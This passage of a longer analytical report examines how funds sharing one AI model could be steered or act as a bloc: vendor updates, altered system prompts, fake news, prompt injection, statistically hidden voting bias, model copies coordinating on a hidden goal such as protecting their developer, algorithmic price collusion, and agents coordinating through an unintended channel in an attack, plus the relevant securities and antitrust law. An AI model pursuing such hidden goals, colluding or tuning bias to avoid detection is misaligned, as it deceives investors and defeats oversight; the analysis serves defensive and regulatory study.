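The true figure is probably lower, because support was already falling. Georgeson puts support at 39% in 2022, 24% in 2023 and 21% in 2024. It fell 3 points in 2024 even though ISS had raised its own support rate from 56% to 61%. If other causes lowered support by another 3 points in 2025, ISS accounts for the remaining 3, or about 6.5% of the votes per recommendation.

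Fund managers had their own reasons for supporting fewer environmental proposals. Mondaq's *No Environmental Shareholder Resolutions Passed During 2025 Proxy Season* (2025) reports that political scrutiny made investors reluctant to support these proposals in public, and that companies were already disclosing more about the climate. ISS's *2025 United States Proxy Season Review* (2025) also attributes the decline partly to the prescriptive wording of some proposals.

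The ballot also changed, because new SEC guidance made it easier for companies to leave proposals off. By June 2025 they had omitted 105 environmental and social proposals, up from 39 a year earlier. These omissions could have raised or lowered average support, depending on which proposals were left off. ISS-Corporate's *Governance Proposals Dominate the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that average support for environmental proposals rose in 2026, which suggests that the smaller number of proposals were better targeted. ISS had hardly returned to its old approach, since it backed only two of 34 such proposals at S&P 500 companies. The choice of proposals can evidently change average support even when ISS backs few of them.

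### A developer updates the model

A model's developer can affect the clients of many vendors with one update. Those vendors may include proxy advisers. Mondaq (2026) reports that Glass Lewis is adding AI to its own research. If that AI runs on another company's model, an update to the model could change the advice Glass Lewis gives its clients.

The best-documented case of an update gone wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 change to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model so eager to please that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update over two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

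The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured flattery. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The company expected the effect on users to be subtle and made no announcement.

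This case shows how far and how fast an update can spread, but it is not a case of steering. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the result, and a flattering model wouldn't necessarily unite the forty funds. If half of them already preferred the board and half the rival candidates, its answers would support each fund's existing preference. To steer the funds, an update has to push them all the same way.

An update that made a model favour boards might also take longer to notice than ChatGPT's flattery did. Anyone who used ChatGPT could recognise the flattery, but only people who ask about shareholder votes would encounter the tendency to favour boards, and they don't see one another's answers.

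Funds can protect themselves from updates by staying on one version of a model. Developers usually let businesses that connect their own software to a model choose a dated version, which stays the same until the developer retires it. A fund whose staff use an ordinary chatbot gets each update when the developer releases it.

Every fund must eventually switch models when the developer retires the old version. The developer sets the deadline and builds the replacement, but funds normally get notice and can test the new version on past ballots or trades. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a test works only if it measures the right thing, such as how often the model sides with management. A fund that finds a problem can write stricter instructions or move to another developer. In trading, even an untested update might do only limited damage to the market as a whole. In Kohli's simulation,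 false pessimism at a provider serving 40% of agents caused a fall of 0.67%.

### An instruction above the client's own

A chatbot usually receives a system prompt, which is instructions that its operator places above whatever the user types. The operator can change it without retraining the model, which is why OpenAI used it for its first repair. A vendor that builds a product on someone else's model can also add a system prompt.

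xAI's chatbot Grok shows what one unauthorised edit can do. On 14 May 2025 at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers questions on the social network X, according to the company's statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem was over within a few hours, heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports.

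xAI said that the edit had bypassed its normal review. It didn't name the person responsible or explain how they had such extensive access. It was also the second such episode in a few months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February as well, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

Users caught the May edit quickly because Grok's answers had nothing to do with their questions. They would have had more trouble noticing an instruction to favour the board slightly in close decisions, because it would affect only some answers and each would still contain plausible reasons. The two cases are good evidence that people catch conspicuous changes quickly, but any subtle changes that succeeded would have gone unrecorded.

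xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. Publication would help funds that use Grok directly, as long as the published prompt is the one in use. It wouldn't reveal instructions that another vendor had added. A fund could require its vendor by contract to disclose the full prompt and give notice of every change.

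Custom policies offer some protection, mainly when their rules are specific enough to leave the model little room to follow a hidden instruction. Human sign-off would have stopped Grok's irrelevant answers from becoming votes. According to EconoTimes, SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said that managers remain responsible for their votes even when they use proxy advisers. If the same applies to AI, a manager is responsible for a vote that nobody checked, even if a vendor's prompt caused it.

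### False news in a shared feed

Funds with different models and vendors may still read the same news. An employee of their data supplier, a hacker or somebody who gets a false press release published could, within seconds, change what they all read.

Wang and Saxena gave recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google a share position to manage, then showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything. They did the same after reading the false press release that in 2000 had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. Investors believed that release long before language models existed, so the danger is not unique to AI. In Ross and colleagues' market, false commentary also influenced traders that shared a model.

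Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the same decisions as these models. With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The simulation included the trading pause that American exchanges apply to shares in large companies, but the pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline.

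Two safeguards outside the models prevented the crashes. One automatically froze orders without waiting for a model to respond, and the other enforced a hard limit on losses. The simulated crash probably exaggerates the danger, because large funds rarely sell a whole position in one order. The simulation may be more realistic for small investors with simple agents. Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026.

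Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None described both checking a story's source and confirming the story elsewhere before trading. Seven had public code, none of which enforced loss or position limits outside the language model. But these seven releases could not execute orders, so they are weak evidence of what professional funds do.

A simple limit on daily sales could greatly reduce the first day's price fall in the example of the forty funds. If they all sold their 0.5% stakes on one day, they would sell fifty times the normal daily volume. The price would fall by about 14% under the square-root rule, though researchers have tested the rule only on far smaller orders. If each fund could sell no more than 1% of its stake per day without a person's approval, the price would fall by 1.4% on the first day, and the company would have time to deny the story.

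False news is less useful for changing votes, because a company usually has days before a meeting to correct it and funds can often change a vote they have already submitted. Such an attack would work best just before the voting deadline.

### Text written for AI readers

A company can try to influence a model without access to any vendor's systems, because it writes many of the documents that funds give the model. Mondaq advises boards to assume that AI tools may read their disclosures and to make their reasons easy to find and hard to misread. Clearer explanations would also help human readers, and funds have no reason to object to them.

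Estin and colleagues found that AI systems draw on a wide range of online material, and that the amount of material often influences them more than its apparent quality. Arguments about strategy, leadership and better operations had the most influence, while personal attacks and tactical complaints had less. They recommend that both sides in a board contest write with this in mind and keep testing how AI systems respond. If volume matters, a company with a large communications budget could have an advantage over a small shareholder because it can publish more.

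A board preparing for a contested shareholder vote could also ask several chatbots to rate twenty drafts of its letter to shareholders, then publish the one with the highest ratings. The funds' models might rate the drafts differently, since they may be other versions or have other instructions. The board's opponents can run the same tests and publish a reply.

The results may also be hard to predict. Li and Bandyopadhyay gave a single announcement of a share issue to simulated markets in which every agent used the same model. Agents running on Mistral only bought the shares, while those running on Qwen only sold. In their follow-up study, adding comments to the facts reduced net buying for all six announcements, under both wordings. A company that adds commentary to attract buyers could therefore put some of them off. The follow-up didn't separate the effect of the comments from that of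 the extra length.

Documents can also contain commands addressed to the model, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. According to Wang and Saxena, recent research shows that the attack still sometimes works on newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A fund can reduce the risk by using only official filings, giving the model both sides' arguments and having a person read the documents in important contests. Using a second model also helps, unless the same text fools both models.

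### A shift too small to notice

A cautious person who wanted to steer the funds would make a less conspicuous change than the Grok edit. Suppose an update raises each of the forty funds' chance of voting for a proposal from 50% to 60%. Together the funds cast 20% of the votes, so support rises by 20 × 0.10 = 2 percentage points on average.

A single fund could hardly notice an update or instruction that raised its support for contested proposals from 50% to 60%. If it votes on 20 such proposals a year, it would support about 12 instead of 10, and chance typically moves the total by about two. Human sign-off would help little, because each answer would look reasonable and nine out of ten would be the same as before. The shift would be clear over 1,000 independent votes, where support would rise from about 500 to 600 and chance typically moves the total by only about 16.

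The table compares shifts of different sizes. It assumes that the forty funds decide independently and that the contest is even, with the other shareholders' support averaging 40 points out of 80 (standard deviation 10). The last column shows how many independent votes an observer would need to see for an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Chance that each fund votes "for" | Average gain in support | Proposal's chance of passing | Votes needed to detect the shift |
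|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shift) | 0 | 50% | n/a |
| 51% | 0.2 points | 51% | about 20,000 |
| 55% | 1 point | 54% | about 780 |
| 60% | 2 points | 58% | about 195 |
| 80% | 6 points | 72% | about 20 |

Halving the shift roughly halves its effect but quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. A patient person could therefore use a smaller shift to change more results before being discovered. With one independent vote per contest, a shift to 80% would change about 4 results in 20 contests, while a shift to 55% would change about 30 in 780. But in the 2025 season, only 132 votes at American companies had support between 40% and 60%. At that rate, 780 contests would take about six years, and developers replace their models much sooner.

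Correlation between the funds makes detection harder. If their votes are correlated at 0.5, forty votes on one proposal contain about as much information as two independent votes. An observer would then need about 100 proposals to detect the shift to 60%, compared with five if the funds voted independently.

The proposals also change from year to year, so a rise in support might have nothing to do with the model. ISS's support for environmental proposals fell by 46 points, and it is still unclear how much that affected shareholders' votes. A 10-point change in a model's answers would be much easier to mistake for a change in the proposals.

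Running the same ballots through the old and new versions removes this problem. On 1,000 past proposals, a rise in votes in favour from 50% to 60% would mean about 100 extra votes, and a fund or regulator could detect the shift before any real vote took place. The test would need to include the vendor's system prompt, and the developer would have to keep the old version available.

Even this test could miss a shift aimed at a single company, because the past ballots might not include that company. Such a shift could also be much larger. If all forty funds switched from the board to its opponents, the opponents would gain 20 points. Statistics would be of little use with only one vote to examine, so investigators would have to look for the instruction in the vendor's records or compare the reasons the model gave different funds.

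If the bias came from training, there might be no instruction to find. Wang and Saxena's review covers research on planted data and on attacks that alter the model itself, but the attacks it describes on financial agents concern trading, not voting. An outsider who planted text for a future model to learn from couldn't be sure that the developer would use it or that its effect would survive later training. An employee of the developer would have more control. A similar bias could also arise by accident, or from a model pursuing its own goals.

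A fund can protect itself without knowing why a new version of its model votes differently. If the new version supports management on 60% of last year's contested ballots and the old one supported it on 50%, the fund can keep the old version until someone explains the difference.

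## Whether copies of a model could coordinate without instructions

Every form of steering described so far needs a person to change something the funds share, but a misaligned model could steer them without one. Suppose the forty funds use copies of one model, and training has given that model a goal nobody intended, such as keeping its developer in business. Each copy, or instance, works for one fund, has access only to that fund's documents and can't contact the others. Whenever a decision is close, each instance favours the option that serves the goal. The funds would then act as a bloc serving that goal, even though no instance had information about what the others were doing.

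### What would have to be true

The copies would have to pursue the same goal under very different prompts, since one fund may ask for a two-line recommendation and another may supply a long voting policy. They would also have to reach the same conclusions about which companies matter to the goal and which result at each company would help.

The funds' mandates would have to leave the instances some discretion. The model's goals could affect a vote under a case-by-case guideline, but not under a specific rule such as a limit on how many boards a director may sit on. Finally, each fund's reviewers would have to accept the instances' answers. This may be the easiest condition to meet, because a close contest usually has respectable arguments on both sides.

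When several of these conditions are only partly met, the reductions multiply. The shift from 50% to 60% described earlier gave one side 2 percentage points more of the company's votes. If only half the mandates leave any discretion, that side gains 1 point. If one in five of the remaining instances misjudges which side serves the goal and leans toward the other, the gain falls to 0.6 points. In an even contest like the one in the previous section, a 0.6-point gain raises the side's chance of winning from 50% to about 52%.

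A bias toward protecting the model's developer would look much like an ordinary shared bias, and only a comparison of votes across companies would reveal the difference. A model that favours boards in general would support them everywhere, while one that protected its developer would support the board at one of the developer's customers and oppose it at a company that planned to switch to a rival.

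Votes add up, so a copy that can identify which side serves a shared goal can favor that side without predicting what the other copies will do. Coordination becomes a problem when there are several possible targets, or when acting is worth the risk of discovery only if many other copies act too.

### Matching choices without contact

People can match their choices without contact if one option stands out to all of them and each expects it to stand out to the others. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station and have no phones might both go to the big clock. It is no better as a meeting place than any of the platforms, but each expects the other to think of it.

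Suppose each of the forty instances could put pressure on one of ten companies. If they chose at random, about four funds, with a combined 2% of the votes, would pressure each company. If one company stood out enough for 70% of the instances to choose it, 28 funds with a combined 14% of the votes would pressure it.

Copies of one model seem well suited to this, since whatever stands out to one should stand out to the rest. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from May 2026, tested how well AI investors match one another's choices. In their game, fifty investors own a mutual fund, and thirty of them must decide whether to take their money out now or stay. Those who leave get 1. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them, which hurts those who stay. If W investors leave, each one who stays gets:

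2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. Leaving is better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is better when it is above about 0.77, whatever the others do. In between, the best choice depends on how many others leave. When θ is 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if nobody leaves but only 0.72 if all 29 others leave. Staying is better as long as no more than 13 others leave.

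The researchers sent the same prompt to DeepSeek's R1 model thirty times, once for each investor, with the randomness setting at zero. The instances all made the same choice when θ was very low or very high, but they split in the middle range. In their written reasoning, some expected the others to choose what was best for everyone, so they stayed. Others expected the safe choice, gave the two choices even odds or prepared for the worst, so they left. Each approach was defensible, and tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to lead identical copies to different approaches. Anand and colleagues conclude that the copies lacked a shared focal point.

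The copies reasoned much more alike when each investor got its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. When θ was 0.55, all thirty expected the others to leave if their readings fell below some cutoff, and followed the same kind of rule themselves. But fourteen stayed and sixteen left, because their readings differed. To act as a bloc, they would also have had to make the same decision. Forty funds that give a model the same public documents are closer to the first version of the game, in which the copies split.

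These results probably overstate how well instances at real funds would coordinate. The prompt described the other investors and how their choices affected the payoff, whereas a fund that asks how to vote normally doesn't mention other funds, so an instance would have to consider them unprompted. The wording also affected the results, as more instances stayed when the researchers removed every reference to funds and money. However, they tested only one language model, which is now out of date, and newer ones might find focal points more reliably.

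Much simpler programs matched one another's choices better. Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, in which a program starts with no knowledge of the game, tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns. After 500,000 rounds of practice, thirty such programs all switched from leaving to staying at the same θ, about 0.56, in every run.

The programs' agreement could also leave them worse off. In another version, the fund sometimes failed and paid nothing to those who had stayed. Each failure lowered the programs' estimate of what staying was worth, and they stopped trying it before better results could correct the estimate. They ended up leaving together even at values of θ where staying was better whatever the others did.

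### Programs that learn to hold back

The trading programs that Dou and colleagues simulated also used Q-learning, and acting alike was profitable for them. Their restraint, described earlier, arose in one of two ways, depending on the market.

In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignored news about the asset, the last price showed how aggressively the informed programs had traded. After a moderate price move, they all traded cautiously. After a large one, they all traded aggressively for a while, and everyone's profits fell. The threat of this loss made caution worthwhile for each program. The programs exchanged no messages and had no information about who their rivals were, but they all had access to the price.

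In noisier markets, the price revealed too little for this to work, and the programs became cautious through bad luck. Suppose a cautious order earns 5 on average and an aggressive one earns 6. A few unlucky trades can push a program's estimate for the aggressive order down to 4. The program then uses only cautious orders, so the estimate is never corrected. Good luck has no lasting effect, because a program whose estimate for an order is too high keeps using that order until the estimate comes down. When all the programs become cautious in this way, they all earn more. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

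Dou and colleagues say that giving every program the same algorithm and settings helped the programs coordinate but wasn't strictly necessary. They compare traders who rely on similar foundation models to shops that coordinate their prices through a common supplier.

Neither mechanism transfers easily to shareholder votes. Q-learning needs a clear reward after every decision, and a vote seldom produces one. It also needs a lot of practice. Anand and colleagues gave their programs 500,000 rounds. The average mutual fund votes on about 1,500 proposals a season, according to ICI, so it would need more than 300 years to get that many.

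Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. Each firm had its own agent, instructed to maximise the firm's long-run profit. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profits, and wrote notes for the next round. The agents couldn't exchange messages and weren't told that the rival was also an AI.

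The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that the agent should protect profits, and the other pointed out that charging less than the rival usually means selling more. Under both, the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Prices were substantially higher under the first prompt, and the two firms' combined profits came close to what a single monopolist would have earned.

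Fear of a price war seems to be part of the reason. The agents rarely mentioned price wars in their plans, but of the 239 sentences that mentioned one, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding it than to starting it. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

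The main result also held when the two firms used different AI agents and when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, so it is better evidence about current models than the fund experiment. But the test involved only two firms, and such restraint seems to weaken quickly in larger groups, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found for language models that set prices. Dou and colleagues also found less collusion with more traders, which strengthens the earlier doubt that forty funds could collude.

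### Own profit or a common aim

These programs had no common aim. Each worked for its own investor, trader or firm, and they acted alike because they reacted in similar ways or because holding back was profitable for each. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling Dou and colleagues' results "collusion", because collusion means a secret agreement and the researchers say there was none.

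The distinction matters for the forty funds because a program that holds back for profit should stop once holding back is no longer profitable, provided it has learned correctly, while a misaligned model would keep pursuing its goal even when this cost the fund money. The experiments show that AI systems can reach a joint result without exchanging messages, but they aren't evidence that instances at separate funds would share a goal of their own.

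Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 OpenAI agents acted together in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. However, these agents could exchange messages through a channel they had found, which OpenAI did not intend them to have. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether instances that can't communicate would coordinate, but it is a good reason to check whether instances at different funds can communicate.

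### How much the lack of a known case proves

The funds' competing mandates are one reason to doubt that instances would act together. A hedge fund that has bet against a company wants its share price to fall, while a pension fund that owns the shares wants it to rise. To coordinate, the instances would need a hidden goal strong enough to override these conflicting instructions, which developers train models to follow. Trading against a fund's interests would also reduce its returns, which managers watch closely. Voting against those interests would be harder to detect, because one fund's vote rarely has a measurable effect on its returns.

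Models also give inconsistent answers. The chatbots that Estin and colleagues tested sometimes changed their recommendations, and the identical copies in Anand and colleagues' study disagreed with one another. A model this inconsistent could hardly provide forty votes for one side on demand. It could still favor one side slightly, which would leave individual votes unpredictable but give that side an advantage across many funds. This lean would disappear only if the instances were also inconsistent about which side serves the goal.

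Nobody has reported a case of uninstructed coordination by AI models in fund management, but one could have gone unnoticed. Each fund sees only its own model's answers, which are too few to reveal a slight bias. Researchers can compare many funds' voting records, but they can't group the records by model because no public register lists which models the funds use.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 2% chance that such coordination is already happening. If existing checks would catch it nine times in ten, finding nothing should lower that estimate to 0.2%. If they would catch it only one time in twenty, the estimate should fall only to 1.9%. However, weak checks do not justify raising the estimate, and the conditions for coordination are still hard to meet.

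Anand and colleagues want financial supervisors to collect data on the types of AI that market participants use. If the data also named the models, supervisors could compare the votes of funds that share one. Researchers could also look for a hidden goal without any data from funds. They could give one model the same board contest under forty mandates, then change one fact, such as whether the company buys its AI from the model's developer. If the recommendations shifted the same way under mandates that gave no reason to consider that fact, the model would have a tendency that the funds had not asked for. The researchers would then have to find out whether it came from a goal or from a simpler bias in favour of the developer.

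## When the law treats separate funds as one holder

Under section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act, anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares has to disclose it. If two or more holders act as a "group", the law treats them as a single person and adds up their shares. Eleven of the forty funds would together hold 5.5%, which is above the threshold, but they would have to report as a group only if sharing a model counted as acting together.

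### What makes a group

Congress wrote the group rule in 1968 because a syndicate could otherwise split a large stake so that no member had to report. The rule covers holders who act together to acquire, hold or sell shares, and the SEC reads "hold" to include voting. In 2022 the SEC proposed to clarify that a group needs no express agreement. Many investors objected that the SEC might then find a group among investors who had agreed to nothing. The SEC dropped the proposal and instead published guidance in the Federal Register (2023).

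According to the guidance, shareholders can form a group through an informal arrangement, but there must at least be signs that they are coordinating towards a common purpose. Similar actions alone don't prove a group, and coincidental contact doesn't count. Shareholders can discuss a company with one another, meet its managers, jointly submit a non-binding proposal or announce how they will vote without forming a group. They risk forming one if they commit themselves to a course of action, for example by signing a voting agreement.

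Courts can also infer a group from circumstantial evidence, such as strategy meetings, shared complaints about a company's officers or a pattern of coordinated purchases. Funds with a common model could produce such a pattern by accident. If all forty bought the same shares within an hour, an investigator might suspect a plan. The funds' best defence could be their records of what they had asked the model.

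Investors who hold more than 5% of a company's shares must file either Schedule 13D or the shorter Schedule 13G, which is for investors who aren't trying to influence control of the company. The SEC's staff narrowed access to the short form in February 2025. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025) explains in a client note that an investor can still use it after telling a company's management how its views may inform its votes, but may lose it by pressing management to adopt specific measures. This hardly matters to a fund with 0.5%, but it could matter to a manager with 6% that lets an AI agent write to companies on its behalf. The agent could safely explain the manager's voting policy, but if it added that the manager would oppose the directors until they changed course, the manager might have to file the long form.

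### Four ways to share a model

If the forty funds don't know that they use the same model, they aren't a group. The only evidence against them is that they acted similarly, which is not conclusive under the guidance.

Knowing that other funds use the same model probably changes little. A manager can read in the press which models its rivals have bought and still decide alone. The funds could also compare their models at a conference, since the guidance allows a free exchange of views. They would form a group if they agreed to follow the model's answer so that their votes would count for more. The case is harder if each fund keeps following the model because it expects the others to, but nobody has ever said so. An investigator would then struggle to show any arrangement.

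A vendor that tells its clients how to vote comes closer to falling under the rule. In October 2026 the SEC published a report on Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition, and the 2021 contest in which the activist fund Engine No. 1 nominated directors at ExxonMobil. According to Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions, “Group” Formation* (2026), the SEC thinks an intermediary's conduct can be evidence of an implied agreement among its members. Its examples were "flagging" coming votes to members and pressuring members whose votes differ from the rest. Members can't avoid this by declaring that they are not a group. The SEC took no enforcement action but said the same analysis applies to any similar organisation.

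An AI vendor might also flag votes, as ISS's software does with watchlists, but its clients have bought a service, not joined a campaign, and can ignore its advice without penalty. The vendor would look more like the intermediary in the SEC's report if it published a list of clients who voted against its recommendations. The December 2025 executive order raises the same question about proxy advisers.

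In the fourth case, the vendor secretly changes its model's answers to serve its own goal. This is the most dangerous of the four cases, but the group rule applies poorly to it. The funds have no common purpose because they don't know about the goal, and the vendor can't be a group by itself. The SEC might instead treat the vendor as an owner, since its rules count anyone who can direct how shares are voted. That argument would be strongest if the vendor's software submitted votes automatically, and weak if a person at each fund read the advice first.

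One answer in the SEC's guidance comes close to covering this kind of steering. If a large holder privately tells others that it is about to file a Schedule 13D, intending them to buy, and they buy as a direct result, they may all belong to a group. The buyers need not have agreed to anything among themselves. But the answer covers only purchases prompted by a holder who has to file. Critics of an earlier version, which the SEC proposed as a rule, thought it unfair to an adviser who had already decided to buy the same shares.

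The statute applies to persons, and a model is not a person. If the model had developed the goal on its own, an investigator would have no person's purpose to prove.

### Acting in concert in Europe and Britain

European rules on "acting in concert" also depend on an agreement. The EU's Transparency Directive adds up investors' votes when an agreement obliges them to follow a lasting common policy towards a company's management. Its Takeover Bids Directive covers people who cooperate under an agreement, even a tacit, unwritten one, to gain control of a company or defeat a bid for it. Britain's Takeover Code refers to a formal or informal agreement or understanding to obtain or consolidate control.

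Being treated as one holder can require much more than filing a disclosure form. In Britain, holders who act in concert and reach 30% of the votes normally have to offer to buy everyone else's shares. The forty funds, at 20%, would fall below that threshold, but sixty such funds would reach it.

In the first of the four cases, the funds have no understanding, so they are not acting in concert. In the second, a tacit understanding might be enough, but knowing what the other funds use isn't yet an understanding with them. The third case also seems to fall outside the rules, because a vendor's recommendation doesn't oblige its clients to do anything. In the fourth, the funds are unaware of the plan. The word "lasting" matters because funds that follow one model at every meeting behave more as if they had a lasting policy than funds that cooperate in a single contest, although they would still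 need an agreement.

The EU has stricter disclosure rules for proxy advisers than the United States. Iwasaki (2025), in *Proxy Advisors Under Artificial Intelligence*, notes that advisers in the EU must disclose their methods and how they manage conflicts of interest. A 2024 regulation also makes firms that rate companies on environmental and social matters disclose how far they use AI, and Iwasaki argues that the same principles should apply to voting advice. Such disclosure could show that several advisers rely on AI, but it would be less likely to expose a vendor's hidden goal, because outsiders often can't tell from a model's design and data whether its answers are biased. Iwasaki therefore considers protection and rewards for whistleblowers indispensable.

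### Hub and spoke

Competitors can coordinate without meeting, through what antitrust law calls a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Each competitor deals separately with the same supplier or customer, which is the hub, and these dealings are the spokes. The competitors break the law together only if there is also a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors themselves.

Courts can infer an agreement among competitors. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas. The Supreme Court held that it was enough that the distributors knew the plan called for joint action and went along with it. A competitor's knowledge of the others can therefore matter more in antitrust than under the group rule, but only when somebody has invited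 the competitors to act together.

The leading recent test of the theory for software involves RealPage, whose product recommends rents to landlords. A 2022 ProPublica investigation reported that the company helped landlords set rents in a way that legal experts compared to a cartel. The Justice Department and several states later sued. Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) summarises their claim that RealPage collected non-public information from landlords and ran it through its software to align the landlords' prices.

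RealPage settled the Justice Department's antitrust suit in November 2025 without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). It agreed to stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents and to stop training its models on data from active leases. ProPublica adds that the company must remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' prices, and that a court-appointed monitor will check its compliance. The court approved the deal in May 2026, though MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. Two of the landlords have also settled. A judge approved Greystar's deal in March 2026, according to Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026), and LivCor's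 judgment became final by July.

These settlements leave open whether competitors break the law just by using the same algorithm. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) emphasises the competitively sensitive information in RealPage's software, and the company can still sell the software to competing landlords. Forty funds that give a model the same public filings share no such information. A vendor that used each client's planned trades to advise the others would face much greater legal risk.

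The theory doesn't fit shareholder votes well. Landlords compete for tenants, but shareholders of one company own it jointly and vote to make decisions together. Antitrust law becomes relevant when their votes lead rival companies to compete less, which is roughly what eleven states allege against the three big index managers over coal.

Antitrust law is a better fit for trades, because funds do compete to buy and sell. An agreement to hold back orders could be unlawful, but the trading programs that Dou and colleagues simulated learned to hold back without an agreement. The Supreme Court also limited antitrust suits over securities trading in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), finding that such a suit would conflict with the SEC's regulation of share offerings. Private lending may be the most natural target for an antitrust suit. If five credit funds gave one vendor their confidential terms,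 and the vendor used its model to tell all five what to charge a borrower, the arrangement would closely resemble the government's account of RealPage.

### The adviser and the manager

Companies have tried to restrain proxy advisers by having the SEC treat the advisers' recommendations as "solicitation". Anyone who solicits shareholders' votes has to file documents with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. The SEC adopted this interpretation in a 2020 rule. The proxy adviser ISS, which had already sued over earlier guidance, challenged the rule. The SEC later dropped its appeal, but the National Association of Manufacturers continued the case.

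In *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc. v. SEC* (2025), the D.C. Circuit rejected the rule 3–0. The judges found in dictionaries from around 1934, when Congress passed the law, that to solicit meant to ask or plead for something. A client asks its adviser for a recommendation, so if anyone is soliciting, it is the client. The court accepted that advisers influence votes but held that this influence does not amount to solicitation under the law.

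A vendor whose chatbot answers a fund's question is in much the same position as ISS. Even the 2020 rule would probably not have covered the vendor, because it applied only to firms that marketed and sold voting advice as a separate expertise. The fourth case is different because, as the court noted, inducing a shareholder to vote can still be solicitation if the person has a separate purpose of their own. A vendor that secretly slanted its recommendations might therefore be soliciting, although it would reply that the client had asked for the advice.

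The court also pointed out that the Investment Advisers Act imposes duties on most proxy advisers. That law covers people in the business of issuing analyses or reports on securities for pay. A vendor with a dedicated voting product might be covered, while the developer of a general-purpose model would have a stronger argument that it isn't.

The manager that casts the votes must understand each client's objectives and vote in that client's best interest, and the SEC requires it to have policies reasonably designed to achieve this. A manager that gives up part of its voting authority, as the December 2026 guidance allows, owes the same duties for the part it keeps. Mondaq expects managers that vote with AI to need a policy framework, controls and records.

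These duties should make it harder for a vendor to pursue its own goal, since a manager that discovered the goal could not keep following the vendor's advice. But they don't prevent a bloc, because each manager owes them only to its own clients. All forty managers could test the model, document the results and cast the same vote without breaching these duties. If the tests showed that one model gave the best advice, the duty of care would give all forty a reason to choose it.

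### The gap, and the case for leaving it

An investigator has to find an agreement, a common purpose or a communication that connects the funds before adding up their shares or holding them liable together. Funds that share a model can cast matching votes even though each is connected only to the model's vendor. The table applies the American rules to the four cases.

| Case | Section 13(d) group | Solicitation | Antitrust conspiracy |
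|---|---|---|---|
| Funds share a model unknowingly | No | No | No |
| Funds know that others use it | Not from knowledge alone | No | Only if they join a plan for joint action |
| Vendor recommends votes on request | Unlikely, unless it presses clients to conform | No | Unlikely |
| Vendor secretly serves its own goal | Unlikely, though the vendor might count as an owner | Possibly | Unlikely, because the funds agreed to nothing |

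Congress could close the gap by counting funds as a group whenever a common model determines their votes, but ordinary investors would bear most of the burden. A fund with 0.5% of a company would have to know which other funds used its model and how many shares they held that day, and it could not find this in any public source. If 40% of funds used one provider, as in Menlo's figures for businesses, nearly every large company would have a "group" above 5%, and its board would learn almost nothing from the disclosures.

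Members of a group that owns more than 10% of a company may also have to hand over any profit they make from buying and selling its shares within six months. In comments on the SEC's 2022 proposal, investors raised concerns about this liability and warned that shareholders might stop talking to one another. One called the proposed standard "a vague, circular rule". The proposal's supporters replied that ordinary institutions had little to fear, and that sophisticated investors were using the existing rules to build large stakes unseen. That reply is persuasive for investors who coordinate on purpose, but it doesn't justify adding up the shares of funds that only bought the same software.

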